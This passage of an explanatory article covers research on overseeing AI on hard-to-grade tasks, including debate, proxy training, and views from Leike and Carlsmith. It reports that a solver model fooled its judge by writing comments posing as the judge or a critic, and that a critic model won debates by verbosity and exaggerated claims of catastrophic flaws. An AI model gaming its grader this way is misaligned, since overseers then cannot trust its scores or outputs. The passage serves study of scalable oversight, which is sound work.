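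Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions included comments in which she pretended to be the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy rose more slowly but then stayed close to its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
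| Judge with debate | 74.74% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.30% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the accuracy the developer lost by not having an answer key [(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63)]. The gain is only 2 points, but the stability is arguably more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

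Bob learned to fool the judge too. In early runs he won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited his visible criticism to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post about the work that he still used capital letters and declared that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. They accept some dishonesty from Bob, whom they compare to a defence lawyer, because users would see only Alice's answer. But they worry that the word limit could prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake.

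Bob often complained that a problem was ambiguous, for example because it didn't say whether a number had to be real. In mathematics this was mostly nitpicking and rarely won him the debate. But on the question about recording a phone call, "You haven't asked which state" would be the best criticism. Debate could reward a model for noticing missing context, but only if the judge treats failing to ask about it as a reason to reject the answer.

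Debate doesn't help every judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mainly by making it accept fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism. A single round of criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange.

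Researchers disagree about how much the critic needs to learn. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that improving the critic alongside the solver had no measurable benefit over using a fixed critic, although extra rounds did make the judge harder to fool. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, fixed critics did no better than no debate. The results may differ because Gould and colleagues picked the best of several responses instead of retraining the models.

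Debate has also helped people judge more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised it further, to 65.3 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement instead, people's accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

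Even so, human judges were wrong in more than 40 per cent of cases after a debate, when random guessing would have been wrong in 50 per cent. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although the fall could be due to chance.

When similar model judges discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. In mixed groups of models, the opposite happened. These results fit the Institute's concern about shared errors and suggest a developer would do better to use several different judges than several copies of one.

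All these experiments used questions with one right answer, because the researchers needed a way to tell whether debate had worked. Kenton and colleagues say that persuasive nonsense may be much harder to spot on subjective questions. Nobody has yet shown that debate can train a model to weigh ten related papers correctly.

### Hoping that judgement carries over

A developer could also train the model on an easier task instead of grading the hard one. Bowkis and colleagues call the task the developer cares about the *true task* and the easier one the *training proxy*. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because a program can check those predictions, in the hope that the model also gets better at designing new tests. Some people expect that training on more and more checkable tasks will eventually produce good judgement in general.

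There is some evidence that training a model in one kind of judgement improves closely related kinds. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for judging correctly whether a final answer was right also became better at finding the step where the reasoning had gone wrong, in mathematics and in tasks for AI agents. But finding a faulty step in a calculation is similar to checking its result, and the researchers could measure both.

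Measurement is the main obstacle for harder tasks. If developers can't tell a good safety assessment from a bad one, they can't tell whether training on something else has made the assessments better. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts which training improves the assessments, or a better way to grade them. The honesty example has another weakness if existing honesty tests are poor, because a model could learn to predict their results perfectly without learning much about honesty.

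Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that only seem hard to supervise. Researchers could train a model using feedback from non-experts, then ask experts whether its judgement had improved. They could also give a model the notes from a research project that ended after the model's training cutoff, and see whether it reaches the conclusions that later proved correct. The same approach would suit questions that depend on context. For example, a developer could train a model to ask for missing facts about law and housing, then test it on medical questions where doctors know what it should have asked.

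### How much progress has there been?

In January 2026, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his colleagues hadn't made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although they had focused their oversight research on them for much of 2025. They didn't know why. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a model reason about them bring little improvement.

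If that guess is right, the disappointing results reflect the available test tasks more than the methods. People can label a task quickly if they recognise the answer at a glance, and a model may recognise it that way too. Reliable labels are hardest to get for the tasks that need long reasoning.

Leike was nevertheless more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, partly because he thinks developers can make much of the research measurable. One measure is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers, which was 45 per cent in the debate experiment and which an AI researcher can try to raise. Another comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. For other problems, researchers could write a rubric, optimise against it and revise it until it became hard to exploit.

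Leike expects people to be able to follow the work of an AI that does research about as well as they do. If models still lack good taste in choosing experiments, they could run many, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting ones. He says that decisions based on taste took up only a small part of his team's research time.

A reader argues in a comment below the post that this overlooks correlated errors. Errors in human science get corrected partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Developers also can't check the judgement calls separately, because these calls occur throughout the work. Even a routine coding task involves deciding what to plot and which odd results to mention.

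The objection seems strong against using repetition as a safeguard. Repeating an experiment will expose a lucky result, but ten copies of a model that share a mistaken theory will all repeat the mistake. The objection is weaker against measurement itself. An audit that finds real misbehaviour is informative whoever designed it, but when an audit finds nothing, somebody has to decide what that means.

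Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research has a clear score to improve. In normal science, people also have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation by making new predictions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they mostly have to rely on thinking and argument. People have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual questions, which they often disagree about for a very long time.

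Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that experiments can test. He proposes using it to improve methods such as debate, which could then help with conceptual work. He and the Institute's researchers agree that putting together the evidence for a safety assessment takes some judgement that no experiment can settle. But Carlsmith suspects that people could supply most of the conceptual work needed to build a trustworthy AI researcher, whereas Bowkis and colleagues think that people and AI systems could both get that judgement badly wrong without noticing. The ten papers show how that could happen but don't establish how often it would.

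### Freelance work judged by people

People can judge some kinds of work that have no answer key. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests AI agents on real freelance projects. People judge whether a client would find each result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent in the paper succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

A large rise from that starting point would count against the view that AI can improve only where a program can check the answer, because a client's judgement of a design or a video is fuzzy. But the score alone wouldn't show the cause of the improvement, which could be human feedback, larger or better models, or skills carried over from programming and mathematics.

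The index is also weak evidence about tasks that are hard to supervise. A client can usually look at a design and see whether it is good, and the judges have a professional's version to compare it with. For a safety assessment, nobody has a professional's version known to be right, and a reader can't tell by looking whether the risk is 0.6 or 17 per cent. If an agent's work contained a mistake the judges couldn't see, the index would count the work as a success. The projects also come with a written brief, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would notice if the client left out something important.
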